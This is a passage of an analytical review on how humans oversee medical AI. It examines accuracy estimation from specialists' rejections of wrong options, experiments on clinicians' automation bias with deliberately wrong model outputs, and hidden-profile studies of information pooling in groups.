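Yin and colleagues began with standard test sets for language models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, 300 rejections gave an average accuracy estimate of 77.0% for a small OpenAI model over three runs, compared with 78.0% from full labels for all 9,795 questions. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so any one of them could have been far off. On MedQA, a set of four-option questions from medical licensing exams, the average estimate matched the full-label accuracy of 92.7%, and the standard deviation was only 1.5 points.

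They then used two data sets whose answers correspond roughly to professional fields. Medical Abstracts contains summaries of medical papers sorted by type of disease. EDINET-Bench contains Japanese financial reports, and the model has to identify which of 16 industries the company belongs to. The table gives the estimated accuracy in per cent, with the average standard error within a run in brackets.

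| Data set | Full labels | Rejections | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Abstracts | 70.4 (1.0) | 68.8 (1.1) | 69.7 (0.7) |
| EDINET-Bench, 496 reports | 19.4 (7.1) | 10.8 (16.5) | 18.0 (6.5) |
| EDINET-Bench, 3,269 reports | 21.7 (2.9) | 26.6 (5.9) | 22.6 (2.6) |

The medical estimates agree well. The rejections were much less useful on the smaller finance set, where the standard error was larger than the estimate. The published standard errors fit a split of the 496 reports into 31 with full labels and 465 with rejections. With that split and 16 options, each extra answer that avoids the rejected industry adds 3.2 points to the estimate, so fewer than three answers in 465 account for the whole gap between 10.8% and 19.4%. If a model avoided the rejected industry in fewer than 14 of 15 cases, the formula would give a negative accuracy.

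No specialists took part in any of these tests. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they had a program generate the rejections by picking wrong options at random. Rejections made this way satisfy the method's assumptions by construction, and under those assumptions the estimator is provably unbiased. The tests can therefore show how much the estimates vary, but they could hardly have shown that the method fails with real doctors. The researchers describe the work on the medical and financial data as a proof of concept, because collecting tasks beyond any single expert would have cost too much.

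Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, automatically search for better ways to organise a language model's work, and normally need full labels to score each candidate. Using rejections instead, both found systems that did better than hand-designed ones on three test sets. For each program, the main comparison uses either the raw q or the corrected accuracy as the score, whichever worked better, which somewhat overstates the result. On hard science questions, ADAS reached 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the correction, while on Medical Abstracts it reached 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the correction. Yin and colleagues attribute these differences to the correction amplifying noise. That can't be the full explanation, because the correction never changes which of two candidates scores higher on the same rejections. The differences must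 come from how the programs use the size of the scores, or from chance.

### When specialists make mistakes

The derivation assumes that a rejected option is always wrong. Yin and colleagues do not calculate the effect of wrong rejections, so the figures here are not theirs, but they follow from the same formula. Suppose that in the four-option example 5% of the rejections exclude the true answer, and that these mistakes are independent of whether the model is right. On the 95% of questions with correct rejections, the model still avoids the rejected option 90% of the time. On the other 5%, it avoids the rejected option only when it is wrong, which is 30% of the time. So q falls to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87, and the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. In general, if e is the share of wrong rejections, the estimate is too low by e(KA − 1), and collecting more rejections reduces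 the standard error without correcting this bias.

Doctors and models may well find the same cases hard. If all the wrong rejections were on questions the model got wrong, the estimate would be 75%. If they were all on questions it got right, the estimate would be 55%. So without knowing how the two kinds of mistake are related, a hospital couldn't tell whether the model is better or worse than the estimate.

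The nearest evidence on how likely a 5% error rate is comes from *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). Online workers in that study earned three cents per ten pictures for choosing, from four labels, one that did not fit the picture. Depending on the data set, between 2.8% and 5.2% of the labels they chose were the correct ones. The workers also favoured certain labels, such as "airplane", a bias that selecting the specialist at random avoids. Specialists have more training than these workers, but diagnosing an illness is also harder than ruling out a label for a picture.

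A rejection can be wrong only when the question reaches the right specialist, which happens a quarter of the time with four options. For 5% of rejections to be wrong, specialists would have to miss about 16% of the cases in their own field. With 16 options, the same miss rate would make only 1% of rejections wrong, but the formula multiplies errors so much more that an accuracy of 70% would still come out about 11 points too low. Confirmations can also be wrong. If the specialists in the four-option example claimed 5% of the cases outside their fields, about 13% of confirmations would be false, and the estimate from confirmations would be 62% instead of 70%.

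Specialists may also decline to answer. Suppose each question has one tempting wrong option, and all the model's mistakes fall on it. If the specialist for that option said "not sure" half the time and the hospital left those questions out, the estimate would rise from 70% to 82%, because the remaining rejections would mostly concern options the model would never choose. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) criticises oversight methods more broadly for assuming that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, when experts may disagree about some of them, such as "Is this a heart problem?"

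Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that their fields may overlap. They reply that random selection guarantees the even spread of rejections, at least in the setting they consider, and they propose borrowing from existing work on biased, noisy and multiple complementary labels. If the errors are simple and e is known, the true accuracy is (estimate − e) / (1 − eK). In the example, (0.61 − 0.05) / 0.8 gives 70%. But measuring e takes questions with known answers, which the method was meant to avoid. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, report that researchers often assume two to five such examples per class. With five for each of four fields, or 20 in all, specialists who miss 16% of their own cases would miss about three, give or take two, so the size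 of the correction would be very uncertain.

### Single cases

The method works for averages because it reveals a known fraction of the model's mistakes, but most individual mistakes stay hidden, so it is less help to a doctor who wants to know whether the model is right about one patient. Suppose the model's answer in the example is "pulmonary" and the cardiologist's is "not cardiac". The chance that the model is right rises from 70% to 0.7/0.9, or 78%, so the doctor knows little more than before. If the model's answer had been "cardiac", she would know from the cardiologist's rejection that it was wrong, but three other options would remain.

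The doctor could simply ask the lung specialist. If specialists can recognise their own cases, as the method assumes, the specialist in the field that the model named can say whether the model is right. This would also measure one model's accuracy more precisely, since 400 such answers would give a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 4.5. Random selection, however, does not depend on any model's answers, so the same rejections can score a hundred candidate systems, as in the searches with ADAS and AFlow, and the specialists get no hint of the model's opinion that might sway them.

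The doctor could not set an action threshold from accuracy alone, even if the estimate of it were perfect. Accuracy counts a missed heart attack and a missed case of indigestion as one mistake each, and it doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

### Who could run it

Someone first has to turn the task into a multiple-choice question. This format suits naming a disease category better than planning a treatment, where nobody can list all the reasonable plans in advance. Yin and colleagues argue that some open-ended problems can be framed this way. When an online service fails, for example, the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs. Yin and colleagues concede that the method may need revising where the possible answers can't be listed, and that it fails when people can't give even partial answers. The list also has to be complete. If a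 patient's illness is in none of the four fields, every specialist can truthfully say "no", and the formula gives the model a one-in-four chance of being right when it has none.

The specialists need no knowledge of AI, but the method still needs a model expert to randomise the questions, apply the correction, weight the two estimates and notice when the standard error is too large for the result to mean anything. A clinician organising the study might reasonably send each case to the specialist whose opinion seemed most relevant, which could bias the estimate. In the example with one tempting wrong option, if every rejection concerned that option, a model with 70% accuracy would appear to have 10%. Yin and colleagues warn against the similar mistake of asking people to pick the most plausible wrong answer. A hospital manager who saw only the final percentage could not detect either.

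### Later work

Later research on complementary labels has mostly been about how to train models with them. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, study a version in which the annotator says whether the answer lies in a group of options. Such a group resembles a medical specialist's field, which covers many diseases, but a cardiologist's diseases stay the same, while they assume that a computer draws a new group at random for each question. When the group contains one option, their formula uses only the confirmations. They too generated the answers from known labels, and they leave mistaken answers to future work.

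The task remains difficult when there are many options. Mai and colleagues found that training on evenly spread rejections gave only about 6% accuracy on pictures in 100 classes. Accuracy rose to 46% when they grouped similar pictures and offered the annotators, which were AI models, the same four labels for every picture in a group. But the rejections are then no longer evenly spread, so the simple formula for accuracy does not apply. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a training method that does not need an even spread, and Yin and colleagues mention that method as a possible extension.

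Measuring a model with rejections alone is still a weak point. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and their co-authors chose training settings using either complementary labels or the same number of full labels. The models whose settings were chosen with complementary labels were up to about five points less accurate. *CAVA* (2026), which addresses complementary labels that may be wrong, assumes a small set of examples with reliable full labels to identify which of the others are worth using. In a hospital, such a set would have to come from cases whose diagnosis later became certain, or from several specialists examining the same patient.

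## Experiments in which clinicians act on a model's output

A doctor who has a reliable estimate of a model's accuracy must still decide whether to follow its answer for a particular patient. Researchers study this decision by giving clinicians written cases or images together with a model's output, some of it deliberately wrong. Their main concern is automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, aviation researchers first described this bias, and others later documented it among doctors who use decision software. Experiments with deliberately wrong output mostly measure whether clinicians follow wrong advice.

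In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with predictions from a systematically biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell to 61.7%, lower than with no model. When the researchers added explanations of the biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. These clinicians would have made poor overseers because they adopted the model's mistakes.

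On average, though, AI assistance seems to help or to make little difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials of language models. In one, by Goh and colleagues, doctors with OpenAI's GPT-4 diagnosed no better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial by the same group, on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In the last two trials, the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. If a doctor's review adds little to average accuracy, her value as an overseer depends largely on what she does when the model is wrong.

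### When a model helps on average

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a model might have made the mistake without it. To find out what the model contributed, researchers compare people's accuracy with and without it. Let G be the gain in their accuracy on cases where the model is right, and L the loss on cases where it is wrong. If the model is right in a share a of cases, it changes their overall accuracy by

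aG − (1 − a)L

and this is above zero when a is greater than L / (G + L).

The formula has the same form as the one for the action threshold. If doctors gain 10 points when the model is right and lose 20 when it is wrong, the model has to be right in more than 20/30, or 67%, of cases to help them. So a model could help doctors in one hospital and make the same doctors do worse in another where it is less accurate, even if they used it in the same way. They would need a model expert to tell them whether it was accurate enough in their hospital to help.

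The formula also helps in interpreting reassuring results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a model for examining lung tissue. Of 5,264 reviews done with the model's help, only 12, or 0.2%, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. But the model showed a wrong prediction in only 120 of those reviews, so about one in ten of its wrong predictions led to such harm. If the model were wrong in 20% of cases elsewhere, and the pathologists there were equally careful, the harm would affect 2% of reviews.

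### Clinical knowledge

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether clinical knowledge protects people from a model's mistakes. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, and the main published figures match those in the earlier version.

The researchers first asked 623 people without medical backgrounds to judge whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The model was right on ten and wrong on two. With its help, the participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Those who saw only a prediction and the model's confidence in it gained 8.6 percentage points on the photographs where the model was right and lost 14.6 where it was wrong. At those rates, this kind of help raises accuracy on average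 if the model is right more than 63% of the time.

Accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall rise of six points implies a rise of only about one point on melanomas. The model mainly reduced false alarms and did little to prevent the more dangerous mistake of taking a melanoma for a mole.

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a harder task, because they had to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and the photographs covered 34 conditions. On average, the model was right on 9.5 of the 12 photographs. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the model and about 33% of the time with it. The model's wrong predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy. In Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu, the study's lead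 author, attributes this to the fact that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This may be true, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose, whereas lay participants started at about 70%. Together the physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, they would have been right about 44 times without the model. The evidence for their resilience is that they kept most of those right answers.

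The physicians also resisted the model when it was right. If their accuracy was 11.5% when the model was wrong and 33% overall, they ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 39% of the cases where the model had just shown it to them. Their overall accuracy was about 60% when any of their three diagnoses could count. A physician who ignored the model completely would have been perfectly resilient by this standard but no use as an overseer, because an overseer has to accept the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones.

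Because the lay and physician tasks differed, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the model was wrong, and found more such participants among the students than among the physicians. This comparison is fairer, but the measure doesn't separate deferring to the model from not knowing the answer. A physician with an accuracy of 11.5% who never looked at the model's output would have roughly a three in four chance of missing all two or three cases the model got wrong, and so of being classed as deferential. The students may therefore have deferred more or just known less dermatology.

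*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, not from being misled by a wrong one. But the very experienced radiologists could evidently do the task, and they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

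These experiments suggest that clinical experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The physicians in the skin study showed almost no automation bias, probably in large part because of the difficulty of the task.

### Who judges first

Xu and colleagues also varied when the groups saw the model's prediction. Half made a decision before seeing it. The others saw it from the start and later reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden. According to Columbia's account, even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's prediction first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

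The evidence is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders, among both lay people and physicians. The share of deferential lay participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI went first, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who also got an explanation written by a language model. But the study divided 153 physicians into eight groups, one for each combination of order and type of explanation. If the groups were about equal, each had about 19 members, and a 19-point difference amounts to about four physicians.

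Having the doctor decide before she sees the model's output is still an easy precaution, and it leaves a record of what she thought without its influence. A hospital could use such records to calculate G and L for its own staff.

### Explanations

A developer who can't be at the bedside might hope that an on-screen explanation will show the doctor when to distrust the model. In the skin study, researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One group saw only the prediction and a confidence figure. The other three also saw, respectively, a heat map of the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and a paragraph written by a language model. The table gives the lay participants' results in percentage points, and its last column applies the formula to them.

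| Display | Gain when the model was right | Loss when it was wrong | Overall gain | Accuracy the model needs in order to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 8.6 | 14.6 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | 9.5 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | 10.9 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | 13.4 | 21.1 | 7.7 | 61% |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The written explanation did best overall because this model was right 83% of the time. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the written explanation would do worse than a bare prediction with a model that was right less than about 58% of the time. That assumes people would behave the same way with a worse model, although they might notice its errors and trust it less. Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's article that the model's mistakes hurt more than its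 correct answers helped, and that people improved overall because the team had trained a very good model.

The way the researchers produced the written explanations may account for their effect. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, to explain it, even if it was wrong. The text therefore justified a diagnosis that GPT-4V had not made, and contained no information about how the image model had reached it. For one harmless but irregular mole that the image model had misclassified as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Irregular shape is a real sign of melanoma, so a lay person would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

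Physicians gained least from these written explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with a written explanation and by 25.8 with a bare prediction, though Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence track their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask for help, so this could matter more in a hospital than in the experiment, where there was nobody to ask.

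Specialists may benefit more from explanations in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% accuracy with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These averages don't show whether the explanations helped the dermatologists catch the model's mistakes or only accept its correct answers.

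Citations have an effect similar to written explanations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When their own answer had been wrong and the model's was correct, they adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting source and 77% of the time with one. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92% without a supporting source to 35% with one.

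Physicians accepted 34% of the good advice and 8% of the bad when they saw no supporting source, and 77% of the good and 65% of the bad when they saw one. With a source, they accepted more advice but were worse at telling good from bad. The study did not assign supporting citations at random, though, and a physician who already finds an answer plausible may be quicker to judge that a source supports it. Some of the difference could therefore come from the answers rather than the citations.

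Clinicians may also ignore explanations. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* describes an experiment with 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals, including pharmacists and infectious disease specialists. They decided whether patients in written cases could switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, with or without a recommendation from an AI system. They could open an explanation, but did so in only 9% of cases.

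In most cases in that experiment, the AI made little difference to clinicians' decisions, and they could identify and ignore its incorrect recommendations. However, they were significantly more likely to follow it when it advised against switching. CAMO-Net, a research network on antibiotic resistance, connects this to a culture of caution that clinicians described in interviews. It also fits the idea of an action threshold, since a doctor who fears blame for stopping intravenous treatment too early, but expects none for continuing it a few extra days, will need less persuasion to continue. Longer hospital stays and needless intravenous lines both have downsides, so a model that recommends caution too often could do harm even though its advice seems sensible.

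### Training in AI

If clinical experience gives only partial protection, knowing how AI systems fail might add to it. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences have run two randomised trials with physicians trained in AI. The physicians in the first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

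Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians given correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

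The effect of each error was probably larger. Only half of the cases contained one, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the other half, physicians lost about 28 points on the corrupted cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those who looked at them, these physicians lost around 40 points.

The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. It does not show whether the course helps, because every physician in the trial had taken it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the 14-point difference may come from missing the benefit of correct recommendations rather than from being misled by corrupted ones.

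The course also covered only part of what a model expert knows. A physician who has learned that language models make plausible mistakes still needs medical knowledge to work out which three of the six recommendations are wrong. A hospital's data scientist may be able to tell her something more specific, such as that the model does badly on patients over 80 or that its scores are twice the true risk.

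The second trial came closer to providing this kind of information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with deliberate errors in three. All of the physicians had training in AI, so this trial had no untrained comparison group either. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families and was shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

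The improvement is promising, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the traffic light seems more likely to have caused the improvement. ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test is presumably well above 50%, but half of its recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the general accuracy figure would have encouraged the physicians to trust the recommendations too much. This is a small example of distribution shift, in which a figure that was correct for the test questions didn't hold for the cases in the trial.

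The traffic light might work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. But language models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and the light would then show green for a wrong answer. Goldman's warning about experts who are not independent applies to these models too.

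### Displayed uncertainty

Many developers would prefer the model to report how uncertain its output is. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, propose an uncertainty score. Their program compresses an image into a small set of features, then uses these features both to classify the image and to rebuild it. An image unlike those in the training data is hard to rebuild. The score adds up the errors in the rebuilt image, with more weight on the parts that mattered most for the classification. When Wang and colleagues tested it on pictures of blood cells, the wrong classification had the higher score in about 93% of pairs made up of one wrong and one right classification.

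Five medical experts then saw nine pictures with the model's classifications and uncertainty scores. The model was right with low uncertainty on three pictures, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on three. The experts agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses, or 40%. With so few responses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, and even that range assumes the responses were independent, which they weren't. All five experts saw the scores, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed more often without them. The score was also misleadingly low for half of the wrong classifications, so an expert who trusted it in those cases was using it as intended.

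After recording their agreement, the experts saw which parts of the picture had made the model uncertain. Their confidence in wrong classifications with high uncertainty tended to fall, as the designers had hoped. For wrong classifications with low uncertainty, the results were mixed. In four responses, confidence rose, and each time the expert said that the areas of uncertainty matched their own doubts. This reaction is understandable, since people trust colleagues who share their doubts, but the classifications were still wrong.

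The amount of detail in the display may matter too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 adults eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. None of the participants worked in medicine, but all had a degree and some familiarity with data analysis. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could click on links in the answer or search the internet.

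None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. But people who saw shading on individual words agreed with the model on 73% of questions, compared with 67% for people who were shown no uncertainty. They accepted about six percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. Since half of the answers were wrong, the two effects cancelled out. With a more accurate model, the same shading might have raised accuracy by making people agree with the model more often.

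Displaying reasoning steps had a different effect: people were less confident in their own answers, but they also checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the internet for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant said the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, it gave them a false sense of having checked, because their accuracy did not improve.

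The displays could only be as good as the uncertainty figures they were based on. Two of the three used figures that the language model had stated itself, and the third used the probabilities with which it had chosen each word. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such figures are often overconfident, and they deliberately did not select answers for which the figures were good. Their experiment therefore tests how people respond to the uncertainty figures that current methods provide, but not how they would respond to well-calibrated ones. A hospital that wanted to test this would first need a model expert to check the calibration.

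*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco, is designed to test how showing a model's uncertainty affects clinicians. The registry entry lists the trial as not yet accepting participants and gives no results. Under the plan, about 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will read eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses. They will then see a model's output, with or without a 95% interval, and revise their estimates. Half of the outputs will be deliberately misleading.

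The trial will also compare two ways of presenting the model's result. One is the usual probability, and the other starts from the clinician's own estimate and updates it with the model's evidence, using Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the model's result is three times as likely in patients with a clot as in patients without one, the odds become 0.75, and the screen shows 43%. A doctor who started at 50% would see 75% for the same result.

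This rule is attractive because it combines the doctor's impression of the patient with the strength of the model's evidence. But it counts evidence twice if the doctor and the model both used the same facts. If the doctor's 20% already takes account of a fast heartbeat, and the model used it too, 43% is too high. To prevent this, someone has to know which facts the model used. The factor of three also has to be right for the local patients, and a clinician can't tell whether it is, just as she can't with an ordinary score.

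### Written cases and real wards

All these studies leave out much of what happens in a hospital. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases rather than consultations in which the doctor is still collecting information. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or wait a day, any of which might expose a wrong prediction. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the harm from a model's mistakes.

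In other ways, these experiments may understate automation bias. In an editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, Khera and others warned that the time pressure many clinicians face is likely to compound errors from automation bias. Mistakes are also usually rarer in practice than in experiments where a third or a half of the output is wrong. A clinician who has seen a hundred correct predictions in a row probably checks the next one less carefully than a participant who suspects a test.

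In nearly all of these experiments, the model gives a wrong diagnosis, rating or answer that a well-informed person could in principle recognise from the case alone. A clinician could not tell from the patient that a risk given as 15% should have been 7.5%, because only outcome records would reveal the error. Experienced clinicians' resistance to a wrong diagnosis in an experiment is therefore poor evidence that they would detect a miscalibrated score. Participants in a one-off experiment also have no chance to learn from outcomes, as a doctor might over several months.

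Nearly every participant also worked alone. The physicians in Lahore could look up the disease, but they couldn't call someone who had tested the model on local patients. The trials therefore can't show whether a doctor with doubts would have called such a person, whether the answer would have come in time, or whether she would have believed it.

A trial could compare a written note with access to a data scientist as ways to help doctors judge a model's score. Researchers would take a score known to be too high at one hospital and randomly assign doctors to three groups. The first would see the score alone, the second would also get a short note on how the model had performed on local patients, and the third would also be able to question a data scientist. If the note worked as well as the data scientist, hospitals could show it with every score at little cost. If only the data scientist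 helped, hospitals would have to pay for someone to answer doctors' questions.

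## Experiments on groups whose members hold different facts

A data scientist can help a doctor only if their conversation brings up the facts the doctor lacks. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how well groups share such facts, using a task called a hidden profile. The members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone, and most groups miss it.

### How the task works

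Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with three people who have to choose between two options. In this adapted version, there are eleven equally convincing facts, of which four favour option A and seven favour option B.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Better option on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | A, by 4 to 3 |
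| Member 2 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b4, b5 | A, by 4 to 3 |
| Member 3 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b6, b7 | A, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | 4 facts | 7 facts | B, by 7 to 4 |

Everyone arrives preferring A, although the group has more reason to choose B. The members don't have to share all their facts to find this out. If member 1 mentions b2 and b3, the other two each know five facts for B and four for A, so a majority should switch to B.

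In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and each of his rivals had four of each. When every member had read all of these points, 83% of 18 groups chose him. In the other 38 groups, each member had read only two of his good points but all four of his bad ones, and seven groups (18%) chose him. In all seven, at least two members had preferred him from the start.

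Where the information favoured a single rival, discussion made matters worse by raising support for that rival from 61% of members to 75%, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the others might know different things.

"Best" here meant only that other students had rated more of his attributes as desirable, so a group could reasonably prefer another candidate. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed most of that doubt by giving each attribute a numerical rating and paying people for the right choice. Their groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

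In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies from 25 years of research. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports their main results. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with how much the group pooled its unshared facts, and 0.25 with how far it concentrated its discussion on them. Squared, these correlations mean that pooling is associated with about 31% of the variation in decision quality, and concentration with about 6%. So whether an unshared fact comes up at all seems to matter more than how long people spend on it. Neither correlation measures how much decisions would improve if someone made a group share more, because capable groups may both share more and decide better.

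### Teams of doctors

Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two made-up cases to diagnose. The researchers gave all three physicians some of the same information about each patient and divided the rest among them. The teams were more likely to discuss the shared information than the unshared information, and they brought it up earlier. Team leaders repeated more of the case information than the other members did, and they repeated unshared information at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on.

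A second study with the same design and main title, *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), found that teams that pooled more of their unshared information made more accurate diagnoses, while pooling shared information made no difference. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found the same pattern outside medicine, in groups that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award.

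The closest test of a medical hidden profile is *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000). Each of its 24 teams had a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. The three watched different versions of a videotaped interview with an actor playing the patient, then met to agree on a list of possible diagnoses. In half of the cases, a crucial fact appeared in only one version. Teams mentioned unique facts significantly less often than shared ones, and gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often when a unique fact was crucial. The researchers formed the teams for the study, so teams that work together every day might do better.

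Groups of doctors can also get a diagnosis wrong when the evidence is hard to interpret. For *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory* (2009), Semmer, Gurtner and colleagues put 20 groups of physicians through a simulated emergency in which some symptoms suggested the wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the right diagnosis unaided, eight needed help and six missed it.

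### Why unshared facts stay hidden

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each of the three people in the table has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. All three can mention a shared fact, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, while an unshared fact comes up only 30% of the time. On average the discussion will contain 2.6 facts for A and 2.5 for B, so B's lead disappears even though nobody is biased. The gap between shared and unshared facts widens in larger groups, and in a committee of ten a shared fact would come up 97% of the time and an unshared one still only 30%.

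People also defend their first preference. Stasser and Titus expected members to recall facts that support it more easily, and to feel obliged to argue for it. The preference also affects how people judge new facts. According to Nicholson and colleagues, Faulmüller and others calculated that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because members would discount those that contradicted their first preference.

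People also do worse when they learn what the others prefer. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, which Nicholson and colleagues also describe, 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they knew nothing about the other members' preferences. Only 28% did when the researchers showed them made-up preferences for the other members, even if one of these favoured the right answer.

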